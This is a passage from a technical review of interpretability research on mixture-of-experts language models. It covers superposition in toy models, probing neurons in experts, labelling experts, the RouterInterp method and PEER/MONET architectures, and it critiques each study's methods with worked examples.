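ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A router picks k experts, and the model adds up their reconstructions, weighted by the router's scores. Training reduces the error between this sum and the original list.

Chaudhari and colleagues measure superposition as the number of features per dimension:

F = (1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖² / m

Here ‖Wₑ‖² is the sum of the squared entries in expert e's matrix. Each fully represented feature adds about 1 to this sum, so the sum is roughly the number of features the expert represents. pₑ is how much the model uses the expert. A score above 1 indicates superposition; for example, five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions score 2.5.

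The main comparison covers four models with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total.

| Model | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Active / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | – |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell each time the number of experts rose. The models with experts tended to stay near one feature per dimension, the highest ratio at which every feature can have its own dimension.

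The ratio of active to total experts hardly changed, even though this result is often taken as evidence about routing sparsity. Instead, the experts became smaller and more numerous. The formula is also ambiguous, because Chaudhari and colleagues describe pₑ both as the probability that the model uses an expert and as the expert's average weight after routing. Dividing by k gives an average if pₑ is a probability, since the probabilities add up to k. But the weights add up to 1, so dividing by k would cut the 20-expert model's score to a fifth, whatever its experts had learned. The comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model avoids this problem because k is 1 in both.

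Experts reduce interference because features in different experts never share a matrix, but they also leave features out. In a smaller demonstration with six dimensions, the dense model represented ten of 20 features and a model with three experts represented eight. In the main comparison, the dense model rebuilt the input more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

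Even in these simple conditions, many experts had no feature free of superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with 100 features and ten experts, using ordinary random starting values. Of the 1,000 resulting experts, 461 had no such feature, 387 had one, and 152 had more than one. Assigning features to experts through the router's starting values lowered the number with none to 335. When all features were equally important, experts superposed all of them.

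They also prove that experts can in principle avoid superposition altogether if only a few features are ever active at once. The construction gives every possible combination of active features its own expert. That takes 15,504 experts for 20 features with up to five active, and about 17 trillion for 100 features with up to ten active.

#### No sharp phase change

In dense toy models, a slight change in how rare or important a feature is can abruptly alter whether the model ignores the feature, superposes it on others or gives it a dimension of its own. Researchers call this jump a phase change.

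Chaudhari and colleagues looked for these boundaries in models with two or three features and one active expert. They trained ten models at each setting and kept the most accurate one. Dense models had sharp boundaries. With two or three experts, most transitions became gradual, and when features were absent roughly 48 to 70 per cent of the time, neighbouring settings often produced different strategies. These toy-model results therefore give no reason to expect a threshold beyond which experts suddenly become easy to interpret.

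It is also unclear what low superposition in a toy model's expert would imply for a whole expert in a language model. Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition, not that each neuron matches one feature. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) add in *RouterInterp* that this measure of superposition describes the weights inside an expert, not the router's choices. An expert could store medicine and cookery in separate directions even if the router sends it tokens about both.

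### Probing neurons in twelve language models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in six MoE models and six dense ones. They used k-sparse probes, a method from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, on 58 concepts. Sixteen were parts of speech, 12 came from LaTeX (such as being in a denominator), 20 came from computer code (such as being in a loop), and ten were surface properties of text (such as containing a digit). For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, and did the following:

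1. For each neuron j, they measured how much its average activation differs between tokens with the concept and tokens without it: aⱼ = |mean(hⱼ with) − mean(hⱼ without)|.
2. They kept the k neurons with the largest differences, for values of k from 1 to 64.
3. They trained a classifier on these neurons with 75 per cent of the tokens and calculated its F1 score on the other 25 per cent.
4. They repeated this for every layer of a dense model and every expert of an MoE model, and reported the best result for each concept.

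For an expert, they used only the tokens that the router had sent to it.

Dense models scored lowest with one neuron and improved as more neurons were added, as superposition would predict. In MoE models, the best expert often had a single neuron that did nearly as well as 64. Herbst and colleagues matched models by active parameters, pairing OLMoE with OLMo-1B, Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-4B, GLM-4.7-Flash with Llama-3.2-3B, and Mixtral with Pythia-12B. The MoE model in each pair did better on nearly every concept.

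Herbst and colleagues also checked whether MoE models score higher simply because they have more total parameters. OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion for each token, but it scored clearly higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all 7 billion. Among the MoE models, those with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which uses 25% of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, but higher than Pythia. The researchers conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

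### Choosing the best of a thousand experts

Reporting only the best result gives MoE models many more chances to succeed. OLMo-1B's best result comes from 16 layers, while OLMoE's comes from 1,024 experts, 64 in each of 16 layers. The dense models have 16 to 36 layers. For all six MoE models, the table multiplies the number of layers by the number of experts per layer, which overstates the total if some layers have no experts.

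| Model | Active / total experts | Layers | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2/8 | 32 | 256 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4/32 | 24 | 768 |
| OLMoE | 8/64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 6/66 | 28 | 1,848 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8/128 | 48 | 6,144 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4/65 | 47 | 3,055 |

Models with sparser routing generally offer more candidates, so the apparent effect of sparsity could partly be an effect of the search.

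Some of this advantage may be real, because a model with more neurons has more chances to contain a clean one, and a clean neuron is useful however many others there are. But the advantage would then come from the number of neurons rather than sparse routing. OLMoE has about 1,050,000 feed-forward neurons, while OLMo-1B has 131,000 and OLMo-7B has 352,000. The comparison with OLMo-7B equalises total parameters but still leaves OLMoE with three times as many neurons.

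The rest could be luck, depending on which data were used to choose the best layer or expert. Herbst and colleagues report scores on the 25 per cent of tokens that they held out, and they describe no separate validation set for making this choice. If they also used the held-out tokens to choose, the reported scores are too high, especially for experts, which are tested on fewer tokens. An OLMoE expert with an average share of the tokens receives 625 of the 5,000, which leaves about 156 for the test, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

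If every probe had a true accuracy of 90 per cent and their errors were independent, the best of 16 dense layers would score about 91.5 per cent on its test tokens by luck alone, and the best of 1,024 experts about 97 per cent. Real probes share tokens and have related errors, so the true inflation is probably smaller. Choosing the expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove this inflation without training a new model.

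### Probing only routed tokens

Filtering the tokens also changes the task, because the original sample is half positive but the tokens that reach a particular expert may not be. If 95 per cent of the sampled tokens that reach an expert contain a digit, a classifier that labels every token positive has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.97, without using any neuron. On the balanced sample, the same classifier has an F1 of 0.67.

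Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acted as a coarse filter, but they don't describe rebalancing the examples afterwards. A search for the highest F1 would favour experts with unbalanced samples. Some of the best scores may measure how well the router sorts tokens rather than how clean an expert's neurons are.

The filter is well justified because an expert's neurons never run on tokens routed elsewhere, while a dense neuron processes every token. But if the question is whether the neurons themselves are cleaner, the dense model should be tested on the same filtered tokens. Researchers could run its probes on those tokens, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. They could also repeat the experiment in an MoE model with a frozen random router, which would show how much of the advantage comes simply from dividing the tokens among experts.

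Even a fair probe would show only that some neuron tracks a given concept, whereas "monosemantic" also means that the neuron tracks nothing else. A neuron that responds to both LaTeX fractions and Korean surnames will pass a test for fractions if the negative examples contain few Korean surnames. With one neuron for each of 58 concepts, the test also covers at most 58 of OLMoE's million neurons, selected because they did best. Herbst and colleagues describe the method as comparing upper bounds.

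The concepts are also simple. Except for parts of speech, all the examples were found with pattern-matching rules, so the results provide little evidence about whether ideas such as legal liability or sarcasm have their own neurons.

### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then moved from neurons to whole experts, using their explainer model to label each expert and their scorer model to test the label. To find the passages on which an expert is most active, they score each passage s by

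score(s) = max g(x) ‖E(x)‖

where the maximum is over the tokens x in the passage, g(x) is the expert's routing weight and ‖E(x)‖ is the length of its output vector. The routing weight alone would be misleading because an expert can receive a high weight and then output almost nothing. For example, a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 2 give a score of 1, while a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 10 give a score of 2.

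The experiment covered about 1,100 experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models processed 2 million tokens in passages of 32 tokens, and the 40 highest-scoring passages were kept for each expert. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote a label for each expert based on 20 of these passages and the tokens that the expert promoted most. It then scored the label, using ten of the other passages as positive examples. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3, which has the sparsest routing of the three, were above 0.9.

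These scores reflect each expert at its most coherent, because the passages used to write a label and the positive passages used to test it come from the same top 40. Those 40 passages contain at most 1,280 tokens, or about half a per cent of the 250,000 tokens that an average OLMoE expert processes out of the 2 million. The scores were far lower when Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method on a broader and less balanced sample with a stricter scorer.

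A label can also score above 0.8 without distinguishing an expert from many of its neighbours. If a label fits all of its own expert's passages and a third of an equal number of passages from other experts, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.86. In layer 4 of ERNIE-4.5, about a third of the labels begin with "mid-word", "sub-word" or a close variant. One reads "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms", and another "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns". A person who read the labels for that layer would have little idea which expert to expect for a given word.

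Herbst and colleagues analyse five failed labels, most of which were too narrow. One expert in Qwen3 activates on explanations and general truths of many kinds, but its top passages mentioned Murphy's Law and Socrates, so the explainer limited the label to philosophical, legal or logical propositions. The label scored 0.30. An OLMoE expert received a label about common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages. The expert also completed file paths and words such as "jungle" and "Answers". That label produced no false positives but missed seven of the ten passages it should have matched. These cases are unusually bad, but the mistakes concern each expert's strongest passages, where its pattern should be easiest to see.

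### Testing labels on new sentences

A good label doesn't show that an expert affects the model's output. Herbst and colleagues therefore picked ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 test cases for each expert from the expert's label alone. They checked all 600 cases by hand. Each case has a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

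They measured the expert's contribution with direct logit attribution, a refinement of the logit lens. This method approximates the model's final rescaling with a linear function, then calculates how much the expert's output adds to the target word's score. By this measure, the expert ranked first in its layer, or at least in the top eight, on most of its own test cases. On cases written for other experts, the router left it out about 80 per cent of the time.

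Neither number is very informative without a baseline. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so any expert that runs and helps the target word at all is automatically among the top eight. An expert with no preferences would be left out of 87.5 per cent of the control cases, so being left out of 80 per cent is not evidence of selectivity. The useful evidence is that the router consistently picked the experts on their own test cases, where an expert with no preferences would run only 12.5 per cent of the time. The labels therefore predicted routing on new sentences, at least on sentences written to be typical of the labels.

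Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they didn't remove or change any expert. Direct logit attribution records only what an expert adds directly to the final scores. An expert in layer 4 of 16 may have most of its effect by changing what later layers compute, which this method doesn't measure. The method can also overstate how much the model needs an expert. Suppose an expert adds 2 to the score of "room", but if ablation removes it, the next expert in line runs instead and adds 1.8. Attribution would put the expert's effect at 2, although removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Herbst and colleagues recommend ablation as a check on labels, which they say people should treat as tentative summaries.

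### Experts as performers of small tasks

From the labels, Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are neither specialists in broad subjects nor processors of particular tokens. They argue that most experts perform fine-grained tasks, as in these examples:

| Expert | Apparent task |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Continues chemical and biological words, such as after "amine" in "glutamine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Continues patents and legal citations |
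| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15 | Continues phrases after conjunctions, such as "boots and the like" |
| OLMoE, layer 14 | Supplies the vocabulary of role-playing games |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Closes brackets in LaTeX |
| Qwen3, layer 44 | Supplies place names in Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

In their examples, experts in early layers mostly assemble words, those in middle layers process grammar, those in deeper layers supply subject knowledge, and those in the last layers handle formatting.

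The divergence scores offer some support. In OLMoE's late layers, the words that experts promote differ much more from the layer average when the vocabulary is divided into 5,000 clusters than into ten. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts in broad subjects would already score high with ten clusters. But the clusters group tokens by their place in the unembedding matrix, so a broad cluster may not correspond to a subject. Their only example from the ten-cluster division consists of word stems such as "analys", "synth" and "correl". A biology expert's vocabulary could be spread over several such clusters, so a low score doesn't rule out experts in broad subjects.

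The role-playing expert's label may also fail to describe most of what the expert does. The label scored 0.82, and the expert's strongest passages do concern game rules and characters, but the router mainly sends it common words such as "and", "of" and "into". Herbst and colleagues describe it as an entire expert dedicated to role-playing games. However, an average OLMoE expert processes 12.5 per cent of all tokens, and games must make up a far smaller share of the text. Unless the router uses this expert very rarely, most of what it processes must be about something else.

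This weakens the last step of the argument that experts are readable, which requires the router to send each expert a related family of inputs. Herbst and colleagues assume this when they move from clean neurons to clean experts, but they later describe late-layer experts as taking fairly general inputs and producing precise outputs. Both descriptions could be true if the router responds to context, because their token clusters don't distinguish "and" in a game manual from "and" in a novel. To test this, a researcher would have to sort the expert's ordinary tokens by the text around them.

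### Separating sparsity from everything else

The six MoE models differ in more than routing sparsity. Mixtral has 14,336 neurons per expert, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768. Different companies trained the models on different data, and Herbst and colleagues ran Mixtral at reduced numerical precision to fit it into memory. Two of the four matched pairs combine models from different developers, and Pythia uses a different kind of feed-forward neuron from the rest. With so few models, a trend as the routing ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.06 could reflect any of these differences.

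The OLMo comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of sparse routing because its models belong to one family, but they differ in training data and number of neurons. The choice of what to match can reverse a result. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026), which compares models with fewer than 25 million parameters, an MoE model predicted text better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but slightly worse than one with the same total. Those results measure prediction error, but a comparison of interpretability also has to choose whether to match active or total parameters.

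In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer dense model and a five-layer MoE model, with equal numbers of active parameters, on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. They trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models, on the output of the third layer. It found 18,940 features shared by both models, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the dense model and 910 mainly to the MoE.

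Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati interpret this as a sign that the MoE has fewer but more specialised features. A more specialised feature would normally be active on less text, but the MoE's own features were active more often than the shared ones, and the dense model's own features less often. Some of the features counted as shared also pointed in opposite directions in the two models, so the counts are uncertain. The researchers did not examine what the features represent, and they compared only one MoE with one dense model. A direct test of sparsity would be to train several MoE models on the same data, with the same number and size of experts, and vary only how many experts run on each token.

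## Whether experts combine unrelated features

If an expert labelled "role-playing games" mostly processes other text, that text may be related, such as fantasy novels, or have no connection to games. Lasy and colleagues framed these possibilities as two competing hypotheses about micro-domains, fine-grained categories of input such as anatomy or contract law.

- Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, the router sends similar micro-domains to the same expert, so each expert covers one coherent domain.
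- Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, the router sends dissimilar micro-domains to the same expert, so each expert covers several things that have little in common.

The second name extends the idea of superposition from neurons to experts, with several topics sharing the same expert.

For example, suppose a layer has four experts and processes text from 12 micro-domains. Under the first hypothesis, one expert might handle anatomy, diseases and surgery, and "medicine" would be a good label for it. Under the second, it might handle anatomy, contract law and sonnets, and a person could describe it only by listing them.

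The two hypotheses would agree if a layer had enough experts for each micro-domain to have its own. But most models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer, and language has far more topics, constructions and formats than that, so experts have to combine micro-domains. The sparse autoencoder that Lasy and colleagues trained on one layer of OLMoE, for example, has 32,768 features, or 512 for each of the layer's 64 experts. These counts don't determine which micro-domains an expert combines, since an expert's 512 features could all concern medicine.

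### Two reasons to combine unlike things

The first reason an expert might combine unrelated features is that doing so can reduce interference. As in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that are rarely active together can share neurons with little interference. A feature for diodes and a feature for bruises rarely occur on the same token, while features for the heart and for surgery might both be active on "bypass". A router that reduced interference would therefore group the diode feature with the bruise feature and separate the heart feature from the surgery feature. The expert that handled diodes and bruises would apply one transformation to electronics and a different one to injuries.

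This argument holds only if experts have too few neurons to give each feature its own. The toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues support part of the argument, because a feature in those models competes for space only with other features in the same expert. But the artificial features were independent, so the models had no related features to separate.

The argument also depends on interference between related features being harmful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that it can be helpful. They trained small networks to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. When a network had only 200 dimensions, it placed related words close together, so the presence of "December" raised its estimate for "Christmas". This interference usually helps because the two words tend to occur together.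 The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and returned when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does. These networks had no router, so the result doesn't establish that experts group related features, but it removes a reason to assume that experts separate them.

The second reason is load balancing. Suppose a layer has four experts with one active per token, and two of them handle all medical text. If the load-balancing loss covers a batch that contains only medical text, those two experts each take half the tokens and N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ is about 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2, compared with 1 for an even load. Training then pushes some medical tokens towards the other two experts, regardless of what other text they handle.

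This reason applies only if the loss is calculated over a few documents at a time. Most training software calculated it that way, according to *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It is unclear whether the reason applies to the two models that Lasy and colleagues studied. OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, but software can calculate the loss on small parts of a batch. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for GPT-OSS-20B.

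Even if the premise holds, load balancing explains only why an expert receives tokens from many subjects, not why it would combine unrelated features. An expert that handles only conjunctions would receive tokens from every document and satisfy the load-balancing loss.

### Counting clusters

Lasy and colleagues tested the hypotheses by measuring how varied each expert's features are:

1. For each expert, they selected the 20 SAE features that most strongly support the router's choice of that expert.
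2. A language model described each feature in words, based on the text that activates it most.
3. A second model converted each description into a vector that represents its meaning, and an algorithm sorted the vectors into about 50 clusters.
4. They counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

Lasy and colleagues would expect the 20 features of an expert that covered a single domain to fall into one cluster. If the features were assigned at random to the 50 clusters, the chance that a given cluster received none would be (49/50)²⁰, or 0.668, so the expected number of clusters with at least one feature would be 50 × (1 − 0.668) = 16.6. The actual averages were 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B, both about a third of the way from the random figure to a single cluster. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts retain some thematic coherence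 but cover many separate micro-domains.

Expecting all of an expert's features to fall in one cluster is a very strict test of the domain hypothesis, because if 50 clusters cover the whole of language, a broad domain such as medicine could easily occupy several. Counting clusters also ignores how many features each one contains. An expert with 11 features in a medical cluster and one in each of nine others has a main subject, but it gets the same count as an expert with two features in each of ten clusters.

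They also compared experts with the sources of their text, using about 10 million tokens from 16 collections. For each expert and collection, they calculated

preference = p(collection | expert) / p(collection)

An expert's preference for a collection of text is the collection's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. If code makes up 20 per cent of an expert's tokens but 10 per cent of all tokens, the expert's preference for code is 2. In GPT-OSS-20B, most preferences were close to 1, although a few experts strongly favoured collections such as computer code or scientific papers. This suggests that most experts don't specialise in broad subjects, but an expert could have preferences close to 1 either because it combines unrelated topics or because it performs a narrow task needed in every collection.

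An arbitrary division of tokens among experts would also spread each expert's features over many clusters. Lasy and colleagues reply that the routing is probably not wasteful, because mixture-of-experts models perform well, and that it is not meaningless, because people can understand the resulting descriptions. Neither reply rules out an arbitrary division. Roller and colleagues found that random assignment of tokens also performed well. The choices of a frozen random router would also be predictable from SAE features, because its scores are weighted sums of the hidden state, which the features approximately reconstruct. Repeating the cluster count on such a router would show how much of the variety is specific to trained routers.

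### How RouterInterp describes an expert

If an expert combines unrelated topics, a label based on its strongest passages will probably leave out most of those topics. Lasy and colleagues therefore developed RouterInterp, which looks for an expert's separate topics before describing it.

The method starts from the expert's margin, which is its router score minus the score it has to beat:

mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ

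Here sᵢ is the score of expert i, and τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts, where k is the number the router picks. The router picks the expert when the margin is positive. The contribution of a feature f to the margin is approximately

c = z_f × (d_f · ∇mᵢ)

where z_f is how active the feature is, d_f is its direction, and ∇mᵢ describes how the margin responds to small changes in the hidden state. Suppose an expert scores 2.0 and has to beat 1.7, so its margin is 0.3. If a feature for electronic components is active at strength 4 and each unit adds 0.2 to the margin, the feature contributes 0.8. Without it the margin would be −0.5, and the router would pick another expert.

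The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. For each feature and expert, average the positive contributions on tokens where the router picks the expert, and subtract the average on tokens where it doesn't. A feature that averages 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.4.
2. Assign each feature to at most one expert, preferring the expert for which it scores highest, and keep the top 45 features per expert.
3. For each feature, collect passages in which it is active and the router picks the expert, and others in which it is active but the router doesn't.
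4. Give these passages, grouped by feature, to a language model (Claude Sonnet 5). The model merges similar groups and writes one description of when the expert runs.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then received each description with 100 new passages. The expert had run on at least one token in 15 of them and on none in the other 85. The model judged whether the highlighted tokens in each passage fitted the description. These are the average F1 scores:

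| Method | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Other versions of the experiment help explain the advantage. On GPT-OSS-20B, descriptions based on frequent pairs of tokens were too narrow, with a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.59, while those based on whole passages were too broad, with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.81. Grouping passages by feature gave a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64, so it made descriptions more accurate without making them much narrower.

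A description with that precision and recall would pick out about 20 of the 100 passages, about ten of them correctly, and would miss about five of the expert's passages. This is better than the alternatives but far from a full account of the expert. The descriptions are also long. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description and only about 0.03 to the score.

The test may be easier than predicting routing on ordinary text. An expert that ran on a random 12.5 per cent of tokens would be idle throughout only 1.4 per cent of 32-token passages, so passages in which an expert never runs may be unusual and easier to tell apart from the rest. The scoring model seems reasonably reliable. On 150 passages, people agreed with it 86 per cent of the time and with each other 81 per cent.

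### An expert for bruises and diodes

Lasy and colleagues give the full description of one randomly chosen expert, in layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B. It activates on words for injuries, such as "bruised", and on names of electronic components, such as "diode" and "resistor". It also activates on punctuation and symbols in code, mathematics and legal citations, and on the ends of brand names. Another expert they mention responds to both instructions in the C programming language and the names of herbs and spices.

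A person who saw only the medical passages might call the first expert a medical expert and correctly predict that it runs on "bruised", but would be wrong to assume that it does nothing else. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about studies that find experts for a language or a task. For example, the mathematics experts that Bandarkar and colleagues used to improve answers in other languages may also have unrelated functions. If so, deleting an expert to remove one ability could damage others that nobody tested.

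### Why the rival F1 scores cannot be compared

Herbst and colleagues reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, while RouterInterp scored 0.49 and 0.60. This doesn't mean that their labels were better, because F1 depends on how many of the test passages are positive. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A scorer that always answers "active" has an F1 of 0.67 on the 10 positive and 10 negative passages that Herbst and colleagues used, but 0.26 on the 15 positive and 85 negative passages that Lasy and colleagues used.

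The balance of positive and negative passages also changes the score of a useful label. For example, a scorer given a useful label might accept 80 per cent of positive passages and 15 per cent of negative ones.

| Test set | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 positive, 10 negative | 8 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 15 positive, 85 negative | 12 | 12.75 | 3 | 0.60 |

The label and the scorer's accuracy are the same in both rows. A score of 0.82 in one study and 0.60 in the other could therefore reflect equally good labels.

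The two tests also differ in ways other than balance. When Lasy and colleagues applied the method of Herbst and colleagues to OLMoE, 19 per cent of the labels scored exactly zero, meaning they matched none of the passages on which the expert ran. The later test sampled more ordinary activity, and its scorer rejected matches based only on a shared word, while the original scorer accepted a rough fit. The later test also scored labels on when the router picks an expert, which is what RouterInterp was designed to describe. The labels from Herbst and colleagues partly describe what an expert adds to the output, so the comparison favours RouterInterp.

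### How far the clusters depend on the method

The cluster count can't be more reliable than the features it is based on. In OLMoE, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) left less than 1 per cent of the hidden state's variance unexplained in layer 3 but 22 per cent in the last layer, where Lasy and colleagues counted the clusters. In GPT-OSS-20B, a simple classifier that used SAE features predicted routing with an F1 of 0.79 in layer 20 but only 0.44 in layer 16, where the SAE was least accurate. The SAEs also take the hidden state from before the layer's attention step, while the router takes it from afterwards. If attention adds the information that an expert's tokens have in common, the features will miss it.

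The result also depends on the model that compares descriptions. That model judges the meaning of short texts, so it may separate two features because their descriptions mention different subjects, even if the expert uses them in the same way. The random figure of 16.6 assumes that all 50 clusters are the same size. Suppose instead that ten large clusters contain 80 per cent of the features and 40 small ones share the rest. A random set of 20 features would then occupy

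10 × (1 − 0.92²⁰) + 40 × (1 − 0.995²⁰) = 11.9

clusters on average, close to the observed 10.8 and 11.3. The apparent coherence of experts could therefore come mostly from uneven clusters. Shuffling the actual features among experts and counting again would give a better baseline.

Assigning each feature to at most one expert could make an expert's features look less related than they are. OLMoE runs eight experts on every token, so several experts may depend on the same anatomy feature. If two experts depend on the same 20 medical features and one depends on them slightly more, that expert gets all 20. The other expert's list then contains weaker features, which may have nothing to do with medicine, and the expert looks like a mixture of unrelated topics. The rule could also have the opposite effect by removing general features that would otherwise appear on many lists. Repeating the count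 with shared features allowed would show how the rule affects the result.

### Could one operation unite unrelated topics?

Comparing an expert's features by topic may be the wrong test. An expert that closes brackets, for example, would run on LaTeX, Python and legal citations, so its features would probably fall into three clusters even though it does only one job. Lasy and colleagues themselves suggest that experts may group inputs by the processing each input needs, though they expect one expert to perform several separate operations.

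The expert for bruises and diodes shows how topics that look unrelated could have something in common. Many of its triggers are pieces of words, such as "bruis", "abras", "haemat" and the "rect" in "rectifiers", and it also runs on the ends of brand names. It might therefore help to assemble uncommon words that the tokenizer has split. Herbst and colleagues found experts with that kind of task in other models. Nobody has tested this explanation for the bruises and diodes expert, and it would not account for the punctuation in code and citations.

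In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) provide some evidence that routers respond to something more abstract than the words themselves. They split each hidden state into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that does not. In the middle layers of six models, information about a token's language, identity and position was mostly in the part that does not affect the scores.

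The researchers then grouped GPT-OSS-20B's tokens separately by each part, across layers 8 to 16. Ten tokens sampled from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens when the groups came from the readable part, and 1.1 when they came from the other part. Nearly all groups of both kinds were interpretable. Groups from the readable part thus combined different words with related meanings, while groups from the other part mostly contained repetitions of the same word.

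Ye and colleagues still regard single experts as polysemantic. They argue that the choice of expert in each layer is coarse and that only the sequence of choices has a clear meaning. For example, "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents passed through the same top-ranked expert in each of nine layers. If this is right, bruises and diodes could share an expert in one layer because of some abstract similarity and go to different experts in the next.

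Such paths are weaker evidence about experts than they seem. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one probably have very similar hidden states throughout. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick showed that a linear router gives similar hidden states similar scores, and a router with random weights would do the same. A path can therefore be coherent even if none of its experts has a coherent function. A path also isn't a module, because removing its nine experts would disrupt every other path that uses any of them.

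### Clean neurons and mixed routing

Much of the disagreement between Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues disappears when neurons and routing are considered separately. An expert could have one neuron that responds only to bruises and another that responds only to diodes, and the router could send it both kinds of token. A probe would correctly show that each neuron is monosemantic, and RouterInterp would correctly show that the expert handles unrelated tokens. Herbst and colleagues say they don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

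The same reasoning can partly reconcile the labels. If the expert's output is much larger for bruises than for diodes, all 20 passages used to produce its label may concern injuries. The label "injuries" would then score well on other passages where the output is large, even if most of the text the expert processes is about other things.

The interference argument is harder to reconcile with clean neurons. It relies on unrelated features in the same expert sharing neurons, but a neuron shared by bruises and diodes is polysemantic. If each has its own neuron, there is little interference, so avoiding it is no reason to keep related topics in separate experts. If the neurons are as clean as Herbst and colleagues suggest, mixed routing probably has another cause, such as load balancing or an arbitrary division of the space of hidden states.

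The two studies also disagree about what a typical expert does, although both examined OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts perform one fine-grained task, while Lasy and colleagues conclude that they cover several unrelated micro-domains. Neither study compared an expert's output across its different topics. The expert for bruises and diodes, for example, would have a single function that topic labels miss if it made word endings more likely on both topics, but at least two functions if it made medical words more likely on one and electrical words more likely on the other.

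## Experts built to hold one concept each

An expert may respond to unrelated concepts, such as bruises and diodes, because its layer has too few experts to separate them. One remedy is to give the layer hundreds of thousands of tiny experts. Another is to keep a few large experts but train them so that only a small share of their neurons is active at a time.

### Choosing among a million experts

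An ordinary router compares the hidden state with one row of its matrix for every expert. With a million experts, this would take far more computation than running the few that the router picks. Xu Owen He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, avoided the problem in a design called PEER, which uses a shortcut called product-key retrieval. The experts form a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and the search has four steps:

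1. Each row and each column of the grid has a key, a vector half as long as an expert's full key would be.
2. A small network turns the hidden state into a query, and the layer splits the query into two halves.
3. The layer compares one half with all the row keys and the other half with all the column keys. It keeps the 16 best rows and the 16 best columns.
4. An expert's score is its row's score plus its column's score. The layer adds these up for the 256 experts where a kept row crosses a kept column, and picks the best 16.

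The shortcut finds the same experts as a full search. An expert in the 17th-best row cannot be among the top 16 overall, because 16 experts in its own column score higher. The search takes 2,048 half-length comparisons and 256 additions instead of more than a million full-length comparisons. Eight searches run in parallel, so up to 128 experts process each token.

Each expert is a single neuron:

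E(x) = σ(u · x) v

The vector u determines which hidden states activate the neuron, σ is a nonlinear function, and v is the direction that the neuron adds to the output. The purpose of PEER was efficiency. With the same amount of training computation, replacing one feed-forward network with PEER gave a perplexity of 16.45 on web text, and replacing it with 128 large experts gave 17.12. A dense model scored 18.31.

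### Building experts from shared halves

PEER needs a lot of memory. If hidden states have 2,048 numbers, a million experts take 2 × 2,048 × 1,048,576 parameters, or about 4.3 billion, in every layer. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, reduced this by assembling experts from interchangeable halves, and they did so with interpretability as the aim. Each layer of their model, Monet, stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves. Any bottom half can combine with any top half, which gives 512² = 262,144 experts. Expert (i, j) computes

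E(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x + bᵢ) + cⱼ

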